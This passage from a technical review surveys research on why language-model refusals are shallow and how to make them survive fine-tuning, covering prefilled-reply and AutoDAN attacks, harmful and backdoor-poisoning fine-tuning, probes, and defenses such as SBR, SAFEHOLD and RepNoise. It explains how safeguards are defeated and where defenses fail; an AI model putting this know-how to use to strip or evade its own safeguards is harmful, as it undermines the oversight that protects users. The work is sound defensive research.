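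These tests also don't measure whether the depth itself survives, because a plain request only requires the model to refuse at the start. *Any-Depth Alignment* reports a more demanding test on Gemma 2 9B, in which the model had to refuse after 100 tokens of a harmful answer. A recovery-trained version did so about 90 percent of the time, but only about 10 percent of the time after 50 steps of fine-tuning on Alpaca, a harmless instruction dataset. The models and datasets differ, but the two findings are consistent if harmless fine-tuning preserves the refusal at the start and removes the newly trained ability to stop midway. Ordinary instruction data consists entirely of replies that continue without such a break, so training on it works against that ability.

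Recovery training seems to work somewhat beyond the range it was trained on, at least before any fine-tuning. With 500 tokens of the reply supplied, the recovery-trained Gemma still refused between 47 and 61 percent of the time on four sets of harmful requests, while the original almost never refused. Recovery training helped Gemma much less against attacks that reword the request. AutoDAN, which generates readable attack prompts, succeeded 94 percent of the time against the recovery-trained version and 92 percent against the original. On Llama 2, recovery training cut AutoDAN's success rate from 58 to 2 percent but increased over-refusal.

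### A fine-tuning loss that protects the opening

If harmful fine-tuning works mainly through the first few tokens, a provider could hold those tokens in place and let the rest of the reply change. Qi and colleagues designed a loss for this purpose:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t \frac{2}{\beta_t}\,\log \sigma\!\left(\beta_t \log\frac{p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{p_{\text{aligned}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right)$$

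Here $p_\theta$ is the model in training, $p_{\text{aligned}}$ is a frozen copy of the original, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The number $\beta_t$ sets the strength of the constraint at position $t$. Its effect is easiest to see in the gradient, which is the ordinary fine-tuning gradient multiplied by a weight. If training has made a token $\rho_t$ times as likely as it was in the original model, the weight is

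$$w_t = \frac{2}{1+\rho_t^{\beta_t}}$$

Suppose training has made "Sure" 100 times as likely as before. With $\beta_t = 0.1$, the weight is 0.77 and learning continues almost normally. With $\beta_t = 0.5$ it is 0.18, and with $\beta_t = 2$ it is 0.0002, so that example almost stops raising the token's probability. The researchers used 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the second through fifth, and 0.1 for all later tokens.

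When training begins, the model has not yet changed, so $\rho_t = 1$ and the weight is 1 whatever the value of $\beta_t$. The first updates are therefore unconstrained, and six ordinary updates are enough to ruin Llama 2's refusals. A ten-step warm-up keeps the first updates small. It reduced attack success from 29.1 to 4.6 percent after training on harmful examples, and from 69.6 to 8.1 percent for identity shifting.

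The following table compares ordinary fine-tuning with the constrained loss, again as attack success in percent.

| Fine-tuning data | Llama 2, ordinary | Llama 2, constrained | Gemma, ordinary | Gemma, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9 | 4.6 | 81.6 | 1.9 |
| Identity shifting | 79.5 | 8.1 | 83.6 | 9.1 |
| Backdoor poisoning | 90.9 | 10.9 | 82.3 | 1.9 |
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4 | 3.2 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
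| Database queries | 15.4 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| GSM8K mathematics | 3.3 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 1.7 |

The constrained loss only slightly reduces performance on customers' tasks. Llama 2 scored 50.1 on dialogue summaries with the constrained loss and 51.7 with the ordinary one. The largest drop was in mathematics, where its accuracy was 37.4 percent instead of 41.7 percent. Gemma's accuracy was about the same with either loss.

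The experiments that varied the constraint are probably the paper's best evidence that fine-tuning attacks depend on the first tokens of the reply. With a uniform $\beta_t$ of 0.1, fine-tuning on harmful examples raised attack success to 86.2 percent. A uniform value of 2 held it to 0.5 percent, but the model learned the harmless tasks less well, and its accuracy in mathematics fell to 2.1 percent.

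The constrained loss preserves a shallow safeguard, though, without deepening it. Fine-tuning can still change what the model writes after the fifth token, and the tests used plain requests, so they don't show what the fine-tuned model does once something gets it past the opening. The attacks also predate the defense, and Qi and colleagues acknowledge that attacks adapted to either of their methods may work better.

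This loss only works if whoever runs the fine-tuning chooses to use it, so it suits a company such as OpenAI that offers fine-tuning as a service, but it can't protect an open-weight model. Training on recovery examples doesn't have this limitation, because its effect is already in the weights at release, but it is weaker against harmful data. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) applies a related idea to fine-tuning services, choosing which tokens to protect by how much their probability differs between the aligned and base models.

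### Curriculum training and later tokens

A more recent attempt to change later tokens reorders the training data without changing the text. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) started from versions of Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 8B and Yi 1.5 9B whose refusals others had removed, and retrained them with DPO on pairs of safe and unsafe replies. They first had each model answer every prompt, and treated a pair as easy if the model's answer resembled the safe reply more than the unsafe one. Training then moved from easy pairs to hard ones in three stages. DPO limits how far a model can move from a frozen reference copy, and here the model from each stage became the reference for the next.

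To measure depth, the researchers took 200 unsafe replies and calculated how strongly training had suppressed each token:

$$\delta(t) = \log p_{\text{unaligned}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log p_{\text{aligned}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

This measure tracks only the unsafe token, unlike the KL divergence, and a positive value means that the token has become less likely. Suppression averaged 3.3 with standard DPO and 9.0 with the curriculum across tokens 20 to 100 and the three models. If these values use natural logarithms, a typical unsafe token became about 27 times less likely with standard DPO and about 8,100 times less likely with the curriculum.

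The models also became more resistant to supplied openings. Attack success with 20 harmful tokens supplied fell from 41.6 to 29.1 percent on Llama, from 60.0 to 23.5 on Qwen and from 34.2 to 15.3 on Yi. Over-refusal stayed near zero, and MMLU scores dropped by one to three points.

It is less clear whether the curriculum made the training deeper or only stronger. Total suppression across the reply roughly tripled, while suppression at tokens 20 to 100 rose by a factor of 2.7, so the later tokens did not gain more than the early ones. Changing the reference between stages also lets the model move farther from its starting point. That can't explain the whole benefit, because an older staged method that changes the reference but shuffles the pairs within each stage did worse against supplied openings (43.0 percent on Qwen). For a user, stronger suppression throughout the reply may be just as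 good as deeper training.

Kumar and colleagues did not fine-tune their models again, so the study gives no evidence about durability. The Gemma result above is a reason for caution, because resistance at later tokens disappeared within 50 steps.

*ShallowDefend* (2026) takes nearly the opposite approach and moves the safety decision to a better place. Its model writes an assessment, then commits to a decision, then replies. The trained and untrained versions diverge throughout the assessment, most strongly near the decision and less afterward. Overwriting the decision made replies safer or less safe, depending on the direction of the change. Safety therefore still depends a good deal on the decision, although training also made the reply after it somewhat more resistant.

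### Depth in the reply and depth in the model

"Deep" in all this work refers to position in the reply, not to later layers of the network or to whether a safeguard uses the model's own representation of harm. Training on recovery examples scores only the text the model writes. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026), which reviews explanations for why safety training is so easy to undo, lists concentration on early tokens separately from reliance on a single refusal direction and on a small set of neurons. Qi and colleagues note that safety could be deep in other ways, such as surviving adaptation to a new task.

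Improvements that researchers credit to harm representations may therefore come from training later parts of the reply. Most of the representation methods act on hidden states and also train past the reply's first tokens, whereas ordinary refusal training does neither. Circuit breakers act on hidden states throughout a harmful reply, and HARC includes a loss on the reply's average state.

Against attacks that supply the opening of the reply, circuit breakers reduced the success rate on Llama 3 from 84.9 to 3.3 percent. Training on recovery examples reduced it on Llama 2 from 57.0 to 4.5 percent without targeting hidden states directly. A large improvement on this attack is therefore not, by itself, evidence for anchoring safety to harm representations. The models, requests and graders differ, so these results don't establish which method works better.

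Token depth doesn't explain everything, since HARC also trains on replies and still failed quickly under harmful fine-tuning. That experiment had no recovery-trained model for comparison. Researchers could separate the explanations by training two defenses on the same harmful replies, one with recovery examples and one with a representation loss, and then fine-tuning both on the same harmful data. If both failed at about the same rate, the harm representation would be adding little.

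### Rereading harm during a reply

*Any-Depth Alignment* connects the two kinds of depth. Its main finding is that a model often has the information it needs to stop a harmful answer but doesn't use it while writing. When the researchers paused a reply and inserted the template tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn, models that had been writing harmful text often refused. This fits Zhao and colleagues' earlier finding that part of the decision to refuse forms at these tokens. In an ordinary reply, the model processes them only once, before it writes anything.

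The method comes in two versions, neither of which changes the model's weights. The "rethinking" version inserts the tokens into a copy of the reply at regular intervals and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens. If a refusal appears, the system stops the real reply. Otherwise it discards the copy. The probe version skips the extra writing and applies a linear probe to the hidden state at one of the inserted tokens. Across several model families, such probes classified new text with over 99.5 percent accuracy. Probes on the last ordinary token of the reply did consistently worse.

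With 500 supplied tokens on Gemma 2 9B, the rethinking version refused between 79 and 94 percent of the time, and the probe refused at least 99.7 percent of the time. The rethinking version depends on how readily the model refuses. On Ministral 8B, four prompt attacks still succeeded 60 percent of the time on average with rethinking, compared with 2 percent with the probe. Ministral evidently represents the harm in its replies but usually continues anyway, as the gating interpretation would predict.

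The near-perfect results on supplied text should be discounted somewhat because the probe may partly have learned to recognize one model's style. A fine-tuned GPT model generated both the harmful examples used to train the probe and the harmful openings used to test it, while the harmless examples came from elsewhere. The prompt attacks are better evidence because each tested model wrote its own harmful text. On these attacks, the probe cut average attack success on Gemma from 76.5 to 2.0 percent. IBM's Granite Guardian, a separate guard model, did slightly better at 0.5 percent, so the probe's main advantage is speed. It takes about 25 milliseconds per check regardless of reply length, while a guard model takes nearly half a second for a reply of 10,000 tokens.

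The researchers then fine-tuned the models and tested the defense again. After 1,000 steps on Alpaca, the probe still caught over 99 percent of harmful replies with 100 supplied tokens on Gemma. After harmful fine-tuning, it caught about 90 percent on Gemma and nearly all on Llama 2. They appear to have trained the probe only once, before fine-tuning, so this result is stronger than the high accuracy of newly trained probes described earlier. It suggests that the boundary the probe learned before fine-tuning still separates harmful from harmless states at these tokens.

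The results for prompt attacks are worse. AutoDAN's success rate against the probe on Gemma rose from 2 percent before fine-tuning to 50 percent after 500 steps on Alpaca, and was 44 percent after 1,000. After 1,000 steps of harmful fine-tuning, it was only 12 percent. These figures may overstate the problem, because the researchers counted an attack as successful whenever the probe failed to flag the reply, even if the reply contained nothing harmful. On Llama 2, AutoDAN's success rate was only 4 percent after 1,000 steps on Alpaca.

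As in the earlier probing studies, none of this fine-tuning trained the model to evade the probe, so an attacker who tried to evade it might do better.

Like other monitors, the defense is useful mainly to companies that serve the model themselves. The rethinking version doesn't need access to hidden states. After long harmful openings, it raised the refusal rate of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 from roughly 0–15 percent to at least 90 percent.

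## Protecting safety while a provider fine-tunes the model

A company that fine-tunes models for its customers controls the training loss, so it can add terms that penalize the model for becoming less safe. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) points out that data that isn't openly harmful can still move a model away from its safe behavior, so screening the data isn't enough. The provider then has to choose what to anchor. Safety Bottleneck Regularization (SBR, ICML 2026) anchors an internal state, while SAFEHOLD anchors the model's response to harmful requests. One study has tested both under the same attack, which allows a fairly direct comparison.

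### Ways around internal constraints

Many earlier defenses limit how far training can move a model's weights or hidden states. Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety Anchor* that such limits fail because a large model can compute the same output in many ways. They tested this on Llama 3.1 8B using a harmful score, the percentage of replies to harmful requests that a moderation model classifies as harmful.

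In one test, the model was fine-tuned on harmful examples with a penalty on its distance from the original weights. Between steps 60 and 600, the distance stayed near 0.9, but the harmful score rose from 8 to 73. Learning an ordinary task moved the weights by more than 2, so a limit tight enough to stop the attack would probably also stop customers from training the model on ordinary tasks. A similar penalty on hidden states in every layer did no better. Between steps 120 and 480, the states hardly moved farther from the originals, but the harmful score rose from 12 to 59.

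Other defenses try to block particular harmful directions in the weights. To test this approach, the researchers restricted each update to a randomly chosen subspace. All eight random choices produced harmful scores above 65, and the resulting updates were nearly perpendicular to one another, which shows that blocking a few directions leaves many others available. This is less surprising given that each weight matrix still had one trainable number per output. That amounts to about 1.4 million trainable numbers if the restriction applied to every linear layer, as LoRA did in the researchers' other experiments.

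The first two tests used penalties rather than hard limits, so stronger penalties might have worked. Still, Li and colleagues found that SaLoRA, which keeps updates away from a set of safety-related directions, also gave limited protection against harmful data. When 5 percent of the data was harmful, it lowered attack success only from 94–96 percent to 84 percent on a Llama model and 88 percent on a Qwen model. SaLoRA is more useful when the data is harmless. The Llama model then refused 99 percent of harmful requests, compared with 95 percent after standard LoRA.

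### Holding the last hidden state

However a model rearranges its inner computation, it picks each token using the hidden state $h$ that leaves the last layer. The score of token $t$ is

$$s_t = h^\top w_t$$

where $w_t$ is a fixed vector for that token. Suppose $h$ is (3, 1), the vector for "I" is (2, 0) and the vector for "Sure" is (0, 2). The scores are 6 and 2, so "I" is about 98 percent likely if these are the only options. Training can change every earlier layer, but this probability stays the same as long as $h$ does.

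SBR relies on this bottleneck. Before fine-tuning, the provider runs the original model on a few harmful requests, called safety anchors, and stores the last-layer state at the final token of each prompt. During fine-tuning, it penalizes any movement away from the stored states. For $K$ anchors $x_i$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{customer}} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \lVert h_\theta(x_i) - h_{\text{ref}}(x_i) \rVert_2^2$$

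with $\lambda = 50$. With one anchor, moving the state from (3, 1) to (2, 2) would add 50 × 2 = 100 to the loss. Lu and colleagues mostly used eight anchors, drawn at random from a list of 24 that includes questions about laundering money and evading taxes. None came from the attacker's data.

The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on four ordinary tasks, with harmful examples making up 10 percent of the data. The table gives averages over the tasks. Booster tries to weaken harmful gradients, and Lisa alternates between training on customer data and safety data while limiting how far the weights move.

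| Defense | Harmful score | Task performance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.7 | 78.1 |
| Vaccine | 62.5 | 73.3 |
| Booster | 62.3 | 73.7 |
| Lisa | 52.5 | 73.5 |
| Qi and colleagues' early-token loss | 25.1 | 76.0 |
| SBR | 5.7 | 78.2 |

SBR's score stayed between 4 and 8 as the harmful share of the data varied from 5 to 30 percent. The score was similar on Qwen2.5 7B and reached 10.3 on Gemma 1.1 7B. Under a backdoor attack, the score was 4.7 with SBR and 65.7 without a defense, even though SBR's anchors didn't contain the secret trigger.

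A single anchor lowered the harmful score from 67.8 to about 6. Lu and colleagues explain this by showing that the last-layer states of other harmful requests cluster around the anchor's, at an average distance of 2.5, compared with 6.8 for harmless prompts. But the last-layer state mostly determines the next word, and safety-trained models open nearly all their refusals the same way, so the clustering may reflect that shared opening more than a shared representation of harm. The harmless prompts also came from a dataset of movie reviews, so the comparison doesn't show how close to the anchor harmless requests that sound dangerous would be.

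The penalty failed when the researchers applied it at earlier layers. The harmful score was 76.8 with the penalty at layer 2 and 55.9 at layer 30, compared with 5.8 at layer 32, the last layer. This is discouraging for anchoring safety to harm representations, which form well before the last layer. Even if training keeps the representation at one middle layer fixed, later layers can still learn to turn it into a harmful answer.

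SBR also has a gap, because the final state it constrains determines only the first token of the reply. The model computes a separate final state for each later token from earlier-layer information about the prompt, which SBR leaves free to change. The loss therefore does not directly stop a model from opening with "I" and then complying.

### Refusals that begin and then fail

After harmful fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B often began to refuse and then complied anyway. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* groups the results for 110 HarmBench requests by the probability that the reply would open with a refusal.

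| Probability of a refusing start | Requests | Began with a refusal but turned harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3–0.6 | 10 | 9 |
| 0.6–0.9 | 68 | 52 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 32 | 22 |

Even in the top group, 69 percent of the replies turned harmful, so a stronger start was not enough to keep them safe. This result comes from one model after one kind of training, and the groups are too small to show whether a stronger start helps a little.

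A model completes a refusal only if it keeps choosing suitable tokens. If it does so with probability 0.95 at each token, it completes a 20-token refusal with probability $0.95^{20}$, or about 0.36. At 0.99 per token, the probability is about 0.82. In practice, the odds are somewhat better, because a model that departs from one wording can usually find another. But after harmful fine-tuning, a departure may also lead to the kind of answer the model has just learned to give.

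### Training the complete refusal

SAFEHOLD therefore protects both the start and the rest of the refusal. The provider randomly picks eight of the first 30 harmful requests in AdvBench, a standard collection, and writes one two-sentence refusal for all of them. Every training update includes all eight requests alongside the customer's data.

The first loss, decision-boundary anchoring, keeps the first-token probabilities close to those of the original model. For request $i$, let $q_i(v)$ be the original probability that the reply starts with token $v$, and $p_i(v)$ the current one:

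$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{anc}} = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8}\sum_v p_i(v)\,\log\frac{p_i(v)}{q_i(v)}$$

The second, refusal-path reinforcement, is ordinary refusal training on all $K$ tokens $y_0, \dots, y_{K-1}$ of the fixed refusal:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{path}} = -\frac{1}{8K}\sum_{i=1}^{8}\sum_{c=0}^{K-1} \log p_\theta(y_c \mid x_i, y_{<c})$$

The full objective is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{customer}} + 0.6\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{anc}} + 1.0\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{path}}$$

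The path loss already covers the first token, but it averages over the whole refusal. Suppose the refusal has 30 tokens, and the model gives the first a probability of 0.05 and each of the others 0.99. The path loss is only about 0.11, even though the model would rarely start this refusal. Now suppose the original model opened with a refusal 95 percent of the time and with "Sure" otherwise, and fine-tuning reversed those figures. The anchoring loss is then about 2.65, so it corrects the first token much more strongly than the path loss does.

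### The comparison with five defenses

SAFEHOLD fine-tuned five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on 300 harmful examples for two epochs, using no harmless customer data. It then tested the models on three sets of requests for harmful code. A judge model rated each reply from 1 to 5, and ratings of 3 or more counted as successful attacks.

Besides Vaccine, Lisa and SBR, they tested SafeMERGE and Buffer-and-Reinforce. SafeMERGE merges selected layers with those of the safe model after training. *Jailbreak to Protect* (Ham, Jang and colleagues, 2026) describes Buffer-and-Reinforce, in which the provider attaches a removable LoRA module before training on the customer's data. Because the module already makes the model comply with harmful requests, the customer's harmful examples have a low loss and teach the model little. Afterward, the provider removes the module and adds another one trained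 to restore refusals.

The table gives average attack success over all three tests, attack success on HarmBench's cybersecurity requests alone, and the share of HumanEval's short programming tasks that the models solved. All figures are percentages averaged over the five models.

| | Attack success, three tests | Attack success, HarmBench | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original models | 52.0 | 31.0 | 42.0 |
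| No defense | 95.1 | 97.3 | 38.2 |
| Vaccine | 93.9 | 97.2 | 35.1 |
| SafeMERGE | 82.8 | 86.1 | 34.5 |
| SBR | 73.1 | 63.7 | 36.8 |
| Buffer-and-Reinforce | 49.8 | 28.9 | 33.4 |
| Lisa | 47.4 | 42.3 | 34.8 |
| SAFEHOLD | 23.1 | 22.3 | 48.4 |

SAFEHOLD lowered average attack success by 72 percentage points relative to undefended fine-tuning. It did at least as well as every rival defense on all 15 combinations of model and test. Models fine-tuned with SAFEHOLD refused 2.7 percent of the harmless XSTest questions, compared with 4.3 percent for the original models, 5.5 percent for models using Buffer-and-Reinforce (the next-best defense) and 59.0 percent for models fine-tuned without a defense.

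The original models' attack success rate of 52 percent complicates the comparison. The rate is high partly because a rating of 3 covers replies that engage with a request without being clearly dangerous. SBR is designed only to preserve the original model's behavior, so even a perfect version would score about 52 percent. In practice, SBR prevented roughly half of the increase that harmful fine-tuning caused. SAFEHOLD, Lisa and Buffer-and-Reinforce train on full refusals, so they can make a model safer than the original. On HarmBench, where the original models were safer, Buffer-and-Reinforce came fairly close to SAFEHOLD.

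The coding results are hard to interpret. The SAFEHOLD versions solved more tasks than the original models, though harmful answers and refusals seem unlikely to have made them better programmers. The original Mistral solved only 7.3 percent, so the scores may partly reflect whether a model formats its code as the test expects. With three of the defenses, Mistral solved no tasks. Lisa's version repeated a garbled apology, which may have made Lisa look safer than it was, because unusable replies count as failed attacks.

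SAFEHOLD's lead also depends on the weight of the path loss. Averaging the researchers' results for other weights gives an attack success rate of 48.5 percent at a weight of 0.5 and 37.6 percent at 2.0, compared with 23.1 percent at the default of 1.0. At 0.5, SAFEHOLD does about as well as Lisa and Buffer-and-Reinforce. It is unclear whether the researchers chose the default before seeing these results. They used the rivals' published methods, which might also have improved with tuning on the same tests.

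SBR's 73.1 percent is far worse than the harmful score of 5.7 that Lu and colleagues reported. Their attack was milder, with 10 percent harmful data instead of 100 percent and a learning rate one-twentieth as high. They also tested general harmful requests and used a different grader. SBR may well protect a provider whose customers slip a few harmful examples into an ordinary dataset. The harsher test included no ordinary task for the models to learn, so it doesn't show how much an honest customer would lose by training with SAFEHOLD.

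### Whether preserving internal states is enough

*Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* concludes that preserving internal safety representations is not enough to keep responses safe. Its probe results support a narrow version of this claim, because the undefended models kept information about harm and still complied. But the results don't rule out protecting a model by holding its hidden states in place, since its replies to harmful requests would stay the same if every hidden state on those requests did. Whether such a defense works depends on which states it holds, at which tokens, and how firmly.

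The comparison with SBR provides little evidence about harm representations because SBR anchors the state that selects the first word. SAFEHOLD's ablation is more informative. Anchoring only the first-token probabilities left average attack success at 71.9 percent, close to SBR's 73.1 percent, so anchoring the response was about as effective on average as anchoring the state behind it when both covered only the first token. On Llama 3.2 3B, however, attack success on HarmBench was 97.5 percent with first-token anchoring alone and 52.5 percent with SBR. Adding training on the first token of the fixed refusal lowered average attack success to 61.7 percent. Training on the complete refusal without anchoring gave 43.3 percent, and combining the full refusal and anchoring losses gave 23.1 percent.

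Most of SAFEHOLD's advantage over SBR therefore seems to come from covering the whole refusal and adding new refusal training. Applying SBR's penalty at every token of the refusal would allow a fairer comparison between constraining hidden states and constraining responses. The two are also hard to separate in practice. Although SAFEHOLD does not penalize hidden states, the models' harmfulness directions rotated by an average of only 20.4 degrees with it, compared with 54.4 degrees without a defense.

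LDIFS, a method that holds hidden states in place at several layers and on every token of the customer's data, has worked in some tests but not others. Ham and colleagues found that it kept Llama 3 8B's harmful score at 17.6 even when all the data was harmful, compared with 81.0 without a defense. When 10 percent of the data was harmful, it kept Gemma 2 9B's score at 4.1, but Qwen3 4B's score reached 71.0, almost the same as without a defense. In the same study, the harmful score with Lisa was 73.5 when all the data was harmful, so Lisa's strong results against SAFEHOLD may not carry over to other settings either.

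*Safety-Anchored Fine-Tuning* reports that Vaccine can make the loss of safety worse when the customer's data contains no harmful examples, and that attack success reached 99 percent in one case.

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, compared anchoring internal states with anchoring outputs as defenses against a different problem, emergent misalignment. They trained Qwen2.5 7B on insecure code and on subtly bad legal, medical and security advice, then asked it unrelated questions. Without a defense, an average of 18.8 percent of its answers were misaligned. A KL penalty on its outputs reduced this to 1.6 percent, while LDIFS, which anchors internal states, left it at 18.8 percent. However, LDIFS also barely affected how much of the bad advice the model learned, so the LDIFS penalty may have been too weak.

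The KL penalty stopped the model from learning arithmetic in which the symbols had swapped meanings, and accuracy was at most 1 percent instead of 30 to 38 percent. Because the penalty applies to the customer's own data, it makes it harder to teach the model anything unusual. SBR and SAFEHOLD avoid much of this problem by applying their safety losses only to the provider's harmful requests. For the same reason, they may do little about a model that still refuses those requests but has learned to give bad advice in answer to harmless questions.

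## Training open models to resist later fine-tuning

SBR and SAFEHOLD work only when the provider runs the fine-tuning. Defenses for open-weight models have to make training on harmful data slow, ineffective or destructive to the model. Li and colleagues call these methods immunization. RepNoise, TAR and SEAM all showed considerable resistance in their developers' own tests, but outside tests have found RepNoise and TAR less durable.

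### Representation noising

Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, take the view that safety training leaves a model's harmful abilities in place, so an attacker only has to make them accessible again. Their method, RepNoise, is meant to remove the information a model uses to write harmful answers. They also want the defended model to keep its general abilities, resist harmful examples it hasn't seen, and remain trainable on harmless tasks.

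The training data consists of 10,000 harmful questions from BeaverTails, a large collection of questions and answers that people have labeled safe or unsafe. Each question comes with both a harmful answer and a safe one, usually a refusal. The loss has three terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}} + a\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{noise}} - b\,\log \mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}}$$

The first term, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}}$, is the ordinary training loss on the safe answers. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}}$ is the same kind of loss on the harmful answers, and the minus sign means that training makes those answers less likely. The researchers compute it at every layer, by predicting the next token directly from that layer's states, so changing only the last layers isn't enough. The logarithm keeps this term from dominating: if the harmful loss rises from 2 to 20, its logarithm rises only from 0.69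 to 3.00.

The noise term, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{noise}}$, measures how far the hidden states of harmful answers are from random Gaussian noise, and training reduces that distance. Neither this term nor the harm term applies to the question's tokens, because the model still has to understand a harmful question to refuse it. The procedure takes about two hours on four A40 GPUs, compared with 26 minutes for the larger of the attacks the researchers tested.

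### The information-theoretic argument

Call the harmful input text $X$, the model's hidden states $Z$ and its output $Y$. The model computes $Y$ from $Z$ alone, so the output can't carry more information about the input than the hidden states do:

$$I(X;Y) \le I(X;Z)$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If the hidden states looked like the same random noise for every text, $I(X;Z)$ would be zero, and the model couldn't write an answer that fit the request.

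This explains why a fully noised model would be harmless at release, but a defense against fine-tuning also has to stop the attacker from restoring the information. To analyze that step, Rosati and colleagues use an existing model of how likely training is to get from one set of weights to another. The likelihood depends on the difference in loss between the two sets and on how hard the paths between them are to follow. By their theorem, the starting weights with the least mutual information $I(X;Z)$ also make training least likely to reach the harmful weights.

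The theorem is far from a guarantee. Its derivation omits the random part of training and sets to zero a term that describes whether gradients converge or spread out, though the researchers acknowledge that this term might matter a great deal. The derivation also treats large gradients as a sign of a difficult path, although in plain gradient descent a larger gradient moves the weights farther with each step.

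A more basic gap is that mutual information depends only on the current weights, so it doesn't measure how much they must change to restore the lost information. Suppose a hidden state is $z = wx$ with $w = 0$, so that it carries no information about $x$. If training moves $w$ to just 0.001, $z$ determines $x$ exactly. Because such a small change can restore all the information, the theorem puts no lower limit on the number of training steps an attacker needs.

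In one of the experiments, a randomly initialized model scored between 0.82 and 0.86 for harmfulness, on a scale from 0 to 1, after training on 10,000 harmful examples. Its answers mostly mimicked the training text, so the score overstates the danger. Still, the score rose even though the model started with no learned representation of harm.

### Results by learning rate and number of examples

The researchers attacked Llama 2 7B Chat by fine-tuning it on 1,000 or 10,000 harmful examples at three learning rates. The learning rate sets how far each update moves the weights, so a higher rate generally makes the attack stronger. A classifier trained on BeaverTails scored the models' answers to new harmful questions. All the models in the next table scored 0.05 before the attack.

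| Defense | 3 × 10⁻⁵, 1,000 | 3 × 10⁻⁵, 10,000 | 6 × 10⁻⁵, 1,000 | 6 × 10⁻⁵, 10,000 | 8 × 10⁻⁵, 1,000 | 8 × 10⁻⁵, 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Extra refusal training | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Vaccine | 0.28 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Safe answers plus harmful loss | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
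| RepNoise | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.12 |

RepNoise was the only defense that worked in all six cases. The defended model's scores on general tests hardly changed (from 0.46 to 0.45 on MMLU, for instance), and it learned five harmless text-to-data tasks as well as the original model did. However, its rate of full compliance on XSTest's harmless questions fell from 88 to 71 percent, mostly because it gave more partial refusals.

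In this table, the defenders trained on the same examples the attackers used, which is the best case for a defense. Rosati and colleagues also trained RepNoise on half the examples and attacked with the other half, and the scores stayed between 0.08 and 0.12. Leaving whole categories of harm, such as privacy or violence, out of the defense's training also made little difference.

However, all of those examples came from BeaverTails. An attack with 100 examples from HEx-PHI, a similar but separate collection, raised the score to 0.74, compared with 0.06 for 100 BeaverTails examples under the same settings. Defending against BeaverTails even made the weakest attack with toxic text more effective, raising its score from 0.40 to 0.63. RepNoise therefore seems to resist a particular distribution of harmful text more than harm in general, and a developer can't know which examples an attacker will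 use.

The method is also fragile. A learning rate higher than those in the table defeated it, with a score of 0.74. Small changes to the defense's training settings, such as a second pass through the data, left it with no useful resistance to the strongest attack in the table. In an appendix table, the defense fails against that attack with two of three random seeds, although the accompanying text describes one of those two seeds as unusually robust. Because the same training method can produce a strong defense or almost none, a developer would need to test each defended model before release.

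### Ten thousand extra refusals

The row for extra refusal training tests whether more refusals make safety last longer. Rosati and colleagues took Llama 2 Chat, which already refused almost all the harmful questions, and fine-tuned it to refuse 10,000 questions from BeaverTails. Attacks of every strength then raised its score to between 0.74 and 0.76. The original model scored only 0.47 under the weakest attack, so the extra training gave no protection and may have made the model easier to attack.

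The comparison with RepNoise is fairly well controlled because RepNoise also trains on refusals to these questions. Under the strongest attack, the score was 0.74 with refusals alone, 0.77 when training also made harmful answers less likely, and 0.12 with the full method, so RepNoise's durability must come from what it adds to the refusals.

The control has limits. Llama 2 Chat itself wrote the safe answers in the dataset, so it probably already assigned them high probability and had little to learn from them. That could explain why the extra training didn't help, but not why the model did worse under the weakest attack. The extra training may have adapted the model to the style of the questions, which the attack then reused. The experiment also covered only one model and ordinary refusals at the start of the reply, not the recovery examples that Qi and colleagues found somewhat more durable.

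The result is also consistent with SAFEHOLD's success. SAFEHOLD trains on refusals in every update during the harmful training, so they keep counteracting it. In this control, the refusal training ended before the attack began, as it would for any open-weight model.

### Harm information left after noising

If RepNoise worked by removing information about harm, a linear probe should be less accurate at distinguishing harmful from harmless text afterwards. With the settings used for the main results, the probe's average accuracy across layers fell by only 0.003, which was not statistically significant. Attacking the defended model lowered it by a further 0.006.

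An earlier version of RepNoise, with a much larger weight on one of the loss terms, clearly reduced the probe's accuracy. (The paper is inconsistent about whether that weight applies to the noise or to the harmful answers.) But this version was less resistant to retraining, scoring 0.65 under the strongest attack, compared with 0.12 for the later version. Across these two settings, removing more of the readable information about harm coincided with less resistance.

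The most likely explanation is that a probe measures whether the model recognizes harm, while RepNoise mainly impairs its ability to produce harmful content, as Orgad and colleagues' pruning did. RepNoise acts on hidden states, but there is little evidence that it works by changing the model's recognition of harm.

### Simulating the attacker

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) introduced TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), which runs simulated attacks throughout training. RepNoise also prepares a model for attack, but without running any during training.

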